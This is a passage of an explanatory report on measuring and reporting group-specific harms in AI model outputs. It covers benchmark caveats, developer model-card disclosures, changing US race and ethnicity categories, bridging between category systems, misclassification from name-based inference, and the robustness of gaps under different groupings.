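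However, a large change in score may not reflect a change in bias. Four of the five tests are non-standard versions. CrowS-Pairs, for instance, becomes a multiple-choice question for the chatbot instead of a comparison of sentence probabilities, and the BBQ score is the share of right answers. With one of the wordings, the model is told to reason first, and the last answer letter in its reply of at most 64 tokens is counted. A newer model that reasons longer could run out of space before it answers. This might partly explain why Qwen's BBQ accuracy rose from 41% to 65% and then fell to 43%.

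The study has no results by population group, and 200 items would be too few for them. A random 200 of the CrowS-Pairs items would include about 11 on age and eight on disability, so one changed answer would move the disability score by 12.5 points. Fan and colleagues also saved only the totals, so nobody can run the paired test on their data. Their recommendation is still sensible. They say that a score applies to only one release and that a developer should measure again whenever the weights, the chat format or the training recipe changes.

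### What developers publish

Outsiders learn about most pre-release tests from model cards and system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 such release reports on seven topics. A report got 0 for no evaluation of a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. The average was 0.72. These are the scores of some well-known models on the two topics closest to group harms:

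| Model | Released | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google PaLM 2 | May 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| Google Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | 2 | 2 |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | March 2024 | 3 | 2 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta Llama 2 | July 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta Llama 3 | April 2024 | 1 | 2 |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | 1 | 0 |

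OpenAI averaged 1.47 on bias and 1.18 on unequal performance across all its models, and Anthropic averaged 1.22 and 0.67. Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias has declined. The decline is clear for Google and Meta but less clear for the industry as a whole. The average bias score for all models released in a quarter fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023. Most of those quarters had only 11 to 22 models, so the average depends heavily on which companies released models that quarter.

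Evaluations by outsiders scored far higher, at 2.62. The comparison favors them, because Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. The difference in coverage is still real, and interviews with developers suggest why. An employee of one company said of bias that "it's not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate. Another said that companies worry about toxic output because they understand the risk to their reputation, while gaps in performance are less obvious to them.

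The survey ends in 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models. Bias testing continues, and one recent Anthropic system card has separate sections on BBQ, political even-handedness and child safety. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains Anthropic's political test, which compares how models treat opposing viewpoints, not how they treat different users. Anthropic reports in the summary of the *Claude Fable 5* card that the model performs similarly to its predecessors on prompts about usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. OpenAI states in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18.

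None of these statements includes a rate for a group, a number of prompts or an interval. They also compare one finished model with another, so they cannot show at which training stage a harm appeared. "Similar" is especially hard to interpret, because results could have changed in opposite directions for different groups, as OLMo 2's stereotype scores did.

Some model cards name the groups with the worst results. One on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists age as the weakest BBQ category, with 75% accuracy on ambiguous questions and a bias score of −0.56. It also reports large differences for gender identity and for combinations of race and gender. If −0.56 is the basic score explained earlier, 78% of the answers that named a person went against the stereotype. These results are more informative than an overall score, but the card doesn't give the number of questions, so a reader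 can't tell how much chance could have affected them.

Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice require some developers to monitor their systems after release, but specify no method for analysing the data. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work between companies that supply a model and companies that build products with it. Suppliers would disclose which companies they supply and support research on how training decisions affect fairness. Product companies would report on their users and test for unfairness where the product is in use. This division makes sense for harms that depend on the product, because a bank with a chatbot on its website knows who applies for its loans, while the model's developer does not. However, only the developer has the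 checkpoints from earlier in training.

The developer could publish one line per group, such as "People over 80, 400 prompts: 12 harmful answers after supervised fine-tuning, 26 after preference optimisation; 18 prompts got worse and 4 improved." From that line, a reader can work out that the rate of harmful answers rose from 3% to 6.5%, and can calculate a confidence interval for each rate and a paired p-value of 0.004.

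## How results change when the groups are defined differently

A developer that reports 12 and then 26 harmful answers about people over 80 has already chosen an age cutoff and a way to decide how old the person in each prompt is. Other reasonable choices would give different rates for the same model and answers. Groups shift because governments revise official categories, people describe themselves differently from one year or form to the next, records and guesses differ from what people say about themselves, and analysts merge or split groups.

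### A revised federal standard

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) introduced its racial and ethnic categories for federal statistics in 1977 and revised them in 1997 and 2024. Forms that follow the 1997 version have separate questions on Hispanic origin and race, and classify people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. OMB (2024) replaced the two questions with a single one that lets people choose any number of seven categories, including a new one for Middle Eastern or North African.

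Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts about people who are White by the 1997 definition. The model gives harmful answers to 19 of the 950 prompts about people of European origin and 7 of the 50 about people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, so the harm rate for White people is 2.6%. The developer then adopts the 2024 categories and tests the next checkpoint, which behaves exactly like the last one. The rate for White people drops to 2.0%, and the new Middle Eastern or North African group has a rate of 14%, with no earlier rate for comparison.

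The 2024 version is still formally in force in December 2026, but its future is doubtful. OMB (2025) extended the deadlines but confirmed that the version remained in effect, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. In May 2026 the Census Bureau said it would keep the 1997 categories in its annual American Community Survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). In September the Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the proposal had drawn more than 108,000 comments shortly before the November deadline. The Bureau could still ask in other surveys and use government records, but it hasn't explained how it would produce detailed counts that way.

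If the census dropped its race question, developers would find it harder to weight their raters to match the population by race, because the population shares come from official counts. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, describes the same problem in health statistics, where the census supplies the denominators for birth, death and disease rates.

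### Answers that change with the question

The share of Americans who reported two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020. Contreras notes that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of this increase to better question design, coding and processing. Adding the phrase "Note, you may report more than one group" made people less likely to choose more than one group, so OMB left it out of the 2024 question.

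Some people find that none of the race options describes them. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of Hispanic respondents either gave no race or were counted as "Some Other Race" alone. Combining the race and ethnicity questions greatly reduces such responses, but it may also lead some Afro-Latino people to choose only Hispanic. In interviews with people who had chosen both Hispanic and Black when they signed up, about half chose only Hispanic when they saw the combined question. An earlier large test found no significant difference between the two formats in the number of Afro-Latino people, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

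A developer who surveys raters must also decide how to count people who choose more than one race. Say 60 raters choose only Black and 24 of them (40%) call an answer harmful, while 40 choose both Black and White and 10 of them (25%) call it harmful. The rate among Black raters is 40% if the developer counts only those who chose Black alone and 34% if it counts everyone who chose Black. *Census Bureau Updates on Race/Ethnicity* (Jones, Marks and colleagues, 2024) lists both rules among the acceptable ways to tabulate the new race and ethnicity question. The second rule counts people in every group they choose, so the group counts add up to more than the number of people.

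### Bridging old and new categories

Health statisticians use a procedure called bridging to connect data collected under different categories. They needed it after the 2000 census because the census let people choose several races, but most states' death certificates recorded only one. In *Bridging Between Two Standards for Collecting Information on Race and Ethnicity*, Parker, Schenker and colleagues (2004) explain how the National Center for Health Statistics estimated single-race populations from the census counts.

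Parker and colleagues used a health survey that asked people of several races to pick the one that best represented them. Of those who had named both Black and White, 45.4% picked Black, 26.9% picked White and 27.7% picked neither. Dividing the whole group in the same ratio as those who picked Black or White would assign 63% to Black and 37% to White. They instead used regressions, which let the shares vary with age, sex, Hispanic origin, region and the racial make-up of the county. The share assigned to White then ranged from nearly zero in some states to more than 50% in others.

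The choice of method hardly affected death rates except for American Indians and Alaska Natives, many of whom report several races. In the survey, among people who named both American Indian and White and picked one of them, about 22% chose American Indian. A rule that splits every combination equally would assign 50% of them to that group. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, a study of US veterans, counted 7,173 American Indians and Alaska Natives under one bridging rule and 11,093 under another. If the group had 100 deaths, its death rate would be 13.9 per 1,000 under the first rule and 9.0 under the second.

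The bridge from the 2024 categories back to the 1997 categories works the same way. Jones and colleagues count everyone who chooses only Middle Eastern or North African as White. The old form also asked Hispanic people for a race, so people who now choose only Hispanic have no single equivalent. The bridge divides them in the proportions that Hispanic people reported in 2020: 76.7% White, 9.3% American Indian or Alaska Native, 6.1% Black, and the rest in smaller categories. OMB describes these tools as initial and basic.

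Such fractions estimate a group's size but provide little information about its harm rate. If 4% of answers about people who chose only Hispanic are harmful, splitting that group with the bridge gives each part the same 4% rate, which would hide any extra harm to Black Hispanic people.

A developer with saved checkpoints can often avoid using fractions. If it stores the most detailed description of each case, such as "Lebanese" or "aged 83", it can sort the same prompts under both definitions and recalculate the rates for every checkpoint. Where the detail is missing, as with raters who filled in an old form and have since left, the developer needs an overlap sample of people who answer both forms. It must use that sample to measure both how many people change group and how often the model harms them. In the earlier example, the developer can reconstruct the old series only if it knows that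 5% of White people would move to the new category and that their harm rate is 14%.

### Merging and splitting

Two groups have 50 prompts each. The model gives one harmful answer in the first group and seven in the second, so their harm rates are 2% and 14%. An analyst who considers both groups too small to report merges them into "other", which has a rate of 8%. The merged group's 95% Wilson interval is 4% to 15%, which is narrower than the second group's 7% to 26%, but 8% is not the rate for either original group. An exact test of the difference between the two groups gives p = 0.06, so the analyst has no firm evidence against merging them. This is typical of small groups, because the shortage of data that leads analysts to merge them also makes differences between them hard to detect.

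The merged rate can also change when neither group's rate has changed. If the next test set has 80 prompts about the first group and 20 about the second, the rate for "other" falls from 8% to 4.4%. Using a fixed set of prompts prevents this, but opposite changes in the two groups' rates can still cancel out.

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, studied how finely to divide people into groups, using five prediction tasks built from Californian census data. One label they examined, "Asian Pacific Islander", began as a political alliance in the late 1960s and covers people as different as Japanese and Hmong Americans. They trained a baseline model and five methods meant to make predictions fairer, using broader or finer labels. Which level of detail worked best depended on the method and was hard to predict. They advise choosing the training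 labels by experiment but evaluating on every group the developer knows about.

The advice on evaluation is sound for finding problems, but Wang and colleagues set aside the noise in small groups' rates, which can produce large gaps by chance. Suppose the true harm rate is 4% for everybody and the developer has 3,200 prompts. Dividing the prompts into two equal groups would produce an average gap of about 0.6 points by chance. With 32 equal groups, the average gap between the highest and lowest rates would be about 8 points. A developer therefore can't compare the largest gap under a fine grouping with the largest gap under a coarse one without accounting for this noise.

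Splitting groups has less effect on the overall share of variance between them. In *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, Humbert (2024) fitted MAIHDA, the multilevel model for intersectional groups, to a survey of more than 42,000 people about gender-based violence at European research organisations. Humbert tried all 255 combinations of eight attributes and found no significant relation between the number of groups and the share of variance between them.

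The choice of attributes matters more. Gender, age and ethnic minority status form 60 groups, which account for 6% of the variance. Replacing minority status with whether the person is a student or an employee also gives 60 groups, but they account for 15%. The stability of the overall figure is also weak evidence that the estimates for individual groups are reliable. With all eight attributes, 1,127 groups had at least one member, but 39% of them had exactly one and only 8% had 50 or more. Because of partial pooling, the estimate for a one-person group comes almost entirely from other people's data.

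### Guessing groups from names and dialect

When evaluators have no record of a person's group, they often infer it from the person's name, photograph, birthplace or writing style. But a name may not indicate a person's race, and a person may switch dialect between messages. Even a correct nationality can lead evaluators to the wrong group. OMB notes that in tests of the new Middle Eastern or North African category, most people who identified as Armenian, Somali or Sudanese did not choose it.

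Random errors of this kind shrink a gap, and the amount is easy to derive. Let p be the share of cases labelled B that really belong to group B, and q the share labelled A that really belong to A. If the labelling errors within each true group have nothing to do with harm, then

measured rate for B = p h_B + (1 − p) h_A

measured rate for A = q h_A + (1 − q) h_B

measured gap = (p + q − 1)(h_B − h_A).

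Suppose 10% of 1,000 people belong to B and the rest to A, with harm rates of 6% for B and 2% for A. A name classifier correctly labels 80 of the 100 people in B but wrongly labels 90 of the 900 people in A as B, so 89% of its labels are correct. Only 80 of the 170 people labelled B belong to B (p = 0.47), while 810 of the 830 labelled A belong to A (q = 0.98). The measured gap is therefore 0.45 times the true one, or 1.8 percentage points instead of 4. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,420 cases in each labelled group, compared with about 370 per group if every label were correct.

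A developer who asks a random sample of people how they describe themselves can estimate p and q and divide the measured gap by p + q − 1. This correction more than doubles the standard error in this example, and it works only if the classifier's errors are random. Suppose half of group B writes in a dialect that the classifier recognises, and the model's harm rate is 10% for that half and 2% for everyone else. If the classifier labels only the dialect writers as B, the measured rate for B is 10% and the measured gap is 8 points, twice the true gap of 4.

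Sometimes the signal of a person's group, such as a name, is what researchers want to study. Commenters on the federal standard pointed out that observed race differs from self-described race and can be better for studying discrimination based on how others see a person. When Bone and colleagues changed only the names on job applications, they measured how models respond to names, so the names were not misclassified. Their results don't give the rejection rate for all Black applicants, many of whom have names that don't suggest a race.

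### Official categories and categories chosen with the people concerned

The best argument for official categories is that they are widely used, so a developer can weight its raters to published population shares, compare its results with another developer's, and track the same groups for years. Officials have also tested the categories more thoroughly than any AI company is likely to. The test behind the 2024 revision covered 1.2 million homes, with follow-up interviews in about 75,000 cases. Recent events weaken the argument for following the current standard, but a developer can pick one version, record its date and keep using it. The harder problem is that American categories don't suit a chatbot with users in India or Brazil.

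People in a group often know about distinctions that an official form misses. Middle Eastern and North African Americans had long objected to being counted as White, and merging them with people of European origin would hide harms specific to them, as in the opening example. Consulting a group's members can also show which harms to look for, but it doesn't settle every boundary. Most commenters who addressed the combined question supported it, but some Afro-Latino people opposed it. Armenian groups asked for Armenians to be included in a category that most Armenian respondents don't choose.

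Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, suggest deciding what would be unfair before choosing a metric. An evaluator names the harm or benefit, the attributes that should make no difference to it, and the attributes that can justify different treatment. Fairness then requires that any two groups alike in the justifying attributes have the same distribution of that harm or benefit. Age, for instance, can justify a different answer about the dose of a drug but not a worse answer about how to write a job application. Evaluators must still decide such cases themselves, but the framework requires them to state a reason for including each group in the table. Starting with those reasons seems best. The evaluator can then use official categories where they fit the reason, and finer ones agreed with the people concerned where they don't.

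### Groups found by search

A fixed list can miss a harmed group entirely. Suppose the harm rate is 6% for Black women and White men and 2% for Black men and White women, and the four groups are equally large. The rate is then 4% for each race and each sex. Kearns and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, call this problem "fairness gerrymandering". Their remedy, subgroup fairness, has a computer search a very large collection of groups for violations. Applied to harm rates, it requires that for every group g in the collection

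share of cases in g × |h_g − overall rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. Multicalibration, from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, applies the same idea to predictions. Of all answers that an AI judge considers 30% likely to be harmful, people should find about 30% harmful in every group in the collection. The algorithm looks for a group and a score at which the average error is too large, adjusts the scores there, and repeats until it finds no more. This makes the judge's scores more trustworthy for each group but doesn't reduce harm or make the groups' harm rates equal.

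The case for searching is that nobody has to guess in advance who is at risk, and the extra data needed grows slowly with the number of groups. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a rate estimated from n random cases is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Adding up that chance over K groups and limiting the total to δ gives

n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²) cases per group.

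Humbert's eight attributes define nearly 75,000 groups if each attribute can also be left out. To be 95% confident that every group's measured harm rate is within 2 percentage points of its true rate, a developer would need about 18,600 cases per group, compared with 4,600 if it measured only one group. These numbers are enough for any harm rate. Rare harms need fewer cases, but the ratio is much the same. The main difficulty is reaching 18,600 cases in the smallest groups. A group that accounts for 0.1% of conversations would require a random sample of 18.6 million conversations.

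Subgroup fairness avoids this problem by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of cases. A group with 10 points of excess harm and 1% of cases then scores 0.1 points, while a group with half a point of excess harm and 40% of cases scores 0.2. Wang and colleagues object that this weighting neglects the small groups that intersectional analysis should protect. They are right that these groups should be a priority, but removing the weights wouldn't supply the missing data.

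Testing 75,000 groups at the 5% level would produce thousands of false alarms, so the developer has to retest any flagged group on prompts the search did not use. Some confirmed groups may have no obvious meaning, such as men in their forties who use a particular phrase. These groups can still help an engineer find a fault, but they are a poor basis for a public report.

### The objection to categories

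Critics of racial categories argue that societies made them, often to rank people, and that each new table makes them look more real. A reader who sees a harm rate for "Asian people" may conclude that being Asian is a natural property that explains the rate. The average also hides differences among people in the category. If a developer then trains the model to respond differently to "Asian" users, it builds the category into the product. OMB itself calls its categories sociopolitical constructs and says they don't define race biologically.

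The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) also argues against asking about race, but its reason is that the census exists to apportion seats in Congress and should be "colorblind". That argument isn't relevant to whether a chatbot treats people differently.

A model can respond to a socially made category as strongly as to a natural one, and without rates by category nobody would see the result. Parker and colleagues make a similar case for reporting death rates by race, which show inequalities that other social indicators don't fully explain. The critics are right about how readers can misuse a table, but a developer can answer much of their objection by naming what the model responded to. If a test varied only names, "applications with Black-sounding names" is more accurate than "Black applicants" and doesn't imply that race itself caused the result.

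### Reporting a gap under several groupings

When several definitions are defensible, the developer can calculate the gap under each of them. Suppose it tests two checkpoints on the same 3,000 prompts:

| Age of person in prompt | Prompts | Harmful, earlier checkpoint | Harmful, later checkpoint | Got worse | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 to 69 | 400 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
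| 70 to 79 | 400 | 14 | 28 | 18 | 4 |
| 80 and over | 200 | 10 | 20 | 13 | 3 |

There are several reasonable ways to compare older and younger people. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Comparison | Gap, earlier | Gap, later | Change | 95% interval for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over with under 60 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| 70 and over with under 70 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.9 to 6.0 |
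| 80 and over with under 80 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.5 to 8.3 |
| 80 and over with under 60 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |

The gap widened under every definition, so the conclusion that older people fared worse doesn't depend on the cutoff. The size of the change ranges from 2.6 to 5.0 points depending on the definition, and the developer should report that range with the intervals. The four rows reuse the same answers, so they don't confirm the result independently. All four would be wrong if the prompts about older people were unrepresentative.

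The same table can have rows for official and finer categories, for merged and separate groups, and for self-described and inferred membership. Each row should give the number of cases and where the group labels came from. The table should include only definitions that someone could defend for the harm in question, since irrelevant ones can make any finding look fragile.

A reasonable rule is to name one main grouping and a short list of alternatives in advance. The finding counts as robust if the interval under the main grouping excludes zero and every alternative shows a gap in the same direction that is large enough to matter. Requiring a significant result under every grouping would be too strict, because a fine grouping may have too few cases to detect a gap. If the direction changes between groupings, the developer should report which groups fared better and which fared worse. For example,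 two age groupings could correctly show gaps in opposite directions if harm rose among people in their sixties and fell among those over 80.

The developer has to set these definitions before comparing checkpoints, partly so that it can't pick the ones that give the most convenient result. In the age example, a developer that wanted to play down the problem could choose the cutoff of 60 after seeing the results and report little more than half the change found with the last comparison.

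A change of definition during training can also look like a change in the model. If a better name classifier raises p + q − 1 from 0.45 to 0.90, a constant true gap of 4 points will appear to grow from 1.8 to 3.6 points. The developer should keep the classifier, age bands and merging rules the same for all checkpoints. If it later finds a better definition, it can apply it to the saved answers from every earlier checkpoint and publish both series side by side.
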